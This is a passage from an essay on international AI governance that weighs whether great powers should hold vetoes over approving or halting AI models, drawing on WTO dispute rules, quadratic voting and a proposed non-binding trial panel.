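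The two sides disagree less than they seem to. As with the November 2025 draft, a veto over approvals favours caution, and only a veto over orders to pause or withdraw a model protects the state that built it. The main disagreement is over whether a great power would ever agree to let other states halt its models.

The WTO's history is mixed evidence on whether great powers will accept rulings they cannot veto. The United States and China both accepted reverse consensus, under which a state that loses a case cannot veto the ruling. But the United States later gained something close to a veto by blocking appointments. The stakes at the WTO are also lower. A state that ignores a WTO ruling usually faces higher tariffs, which it can accept in order to keep its policy, whereas a state that ignores a block on a dangerous model may put other countries at risk.

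Posner and Sykes argue in *Voting Rules in International Organizations* that the root problem is intellectual rather than political, because it is hard to design a rule that allows efficient decisions and also protects each member's legitimate interests. They suggest that quadratic voting could solve this in theory. Members buy votes at a price equal to the square of the number they buy. If each state had 100 credits a year, one vote would cost 1 credit and ten votes would cost all 100. If nine governments each cast one vote for a model that State B feared, State B could defeat them with ten votes, but it would have no credits left for the next model. But State A could spend its own credits to cancel State B's votes, so a government that wants certainty would still prefer a veto.

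### Evidence that could change minds

Supporters of a veto should become less confident if the United States or China kept a model off the market because of a foreign evaluator's finding, or ratified a security treaty under which it could be outvoted. If the two governments let a joint team test a model and publish results that embarrassed one of them, that smaller step would also show some willingness to accept an unfavorable outcome.

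Opponents of a veto should reconsider if the body blocked a valuable model developed in a state that held one. They would also have less to worry about if governments rarely used their vetoes, and did so mostly over dangers that later tests confirmed. But if a state vetoed every pause of its own companies' training runs, supporters of the veto would have to explain what that state's membership had achieved.

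The governments could gather some of this evidence before they signed a binding treaty. For two years, a trial panel could vote on real models without legal effect, while each government recorded in a sealed statement whether it would have used a veto. If a veto would have changed one decision in ten, a trial of 22 decisions would have a 90% chance of including at least one such case. The statements would show whether each government objected mainly to its rival's models or to limits on its own. But a government that risks nothing may promise to accept results that it would reject if they were binding, so a trial with no recorded vetoes would be weaker evidence than one with many.
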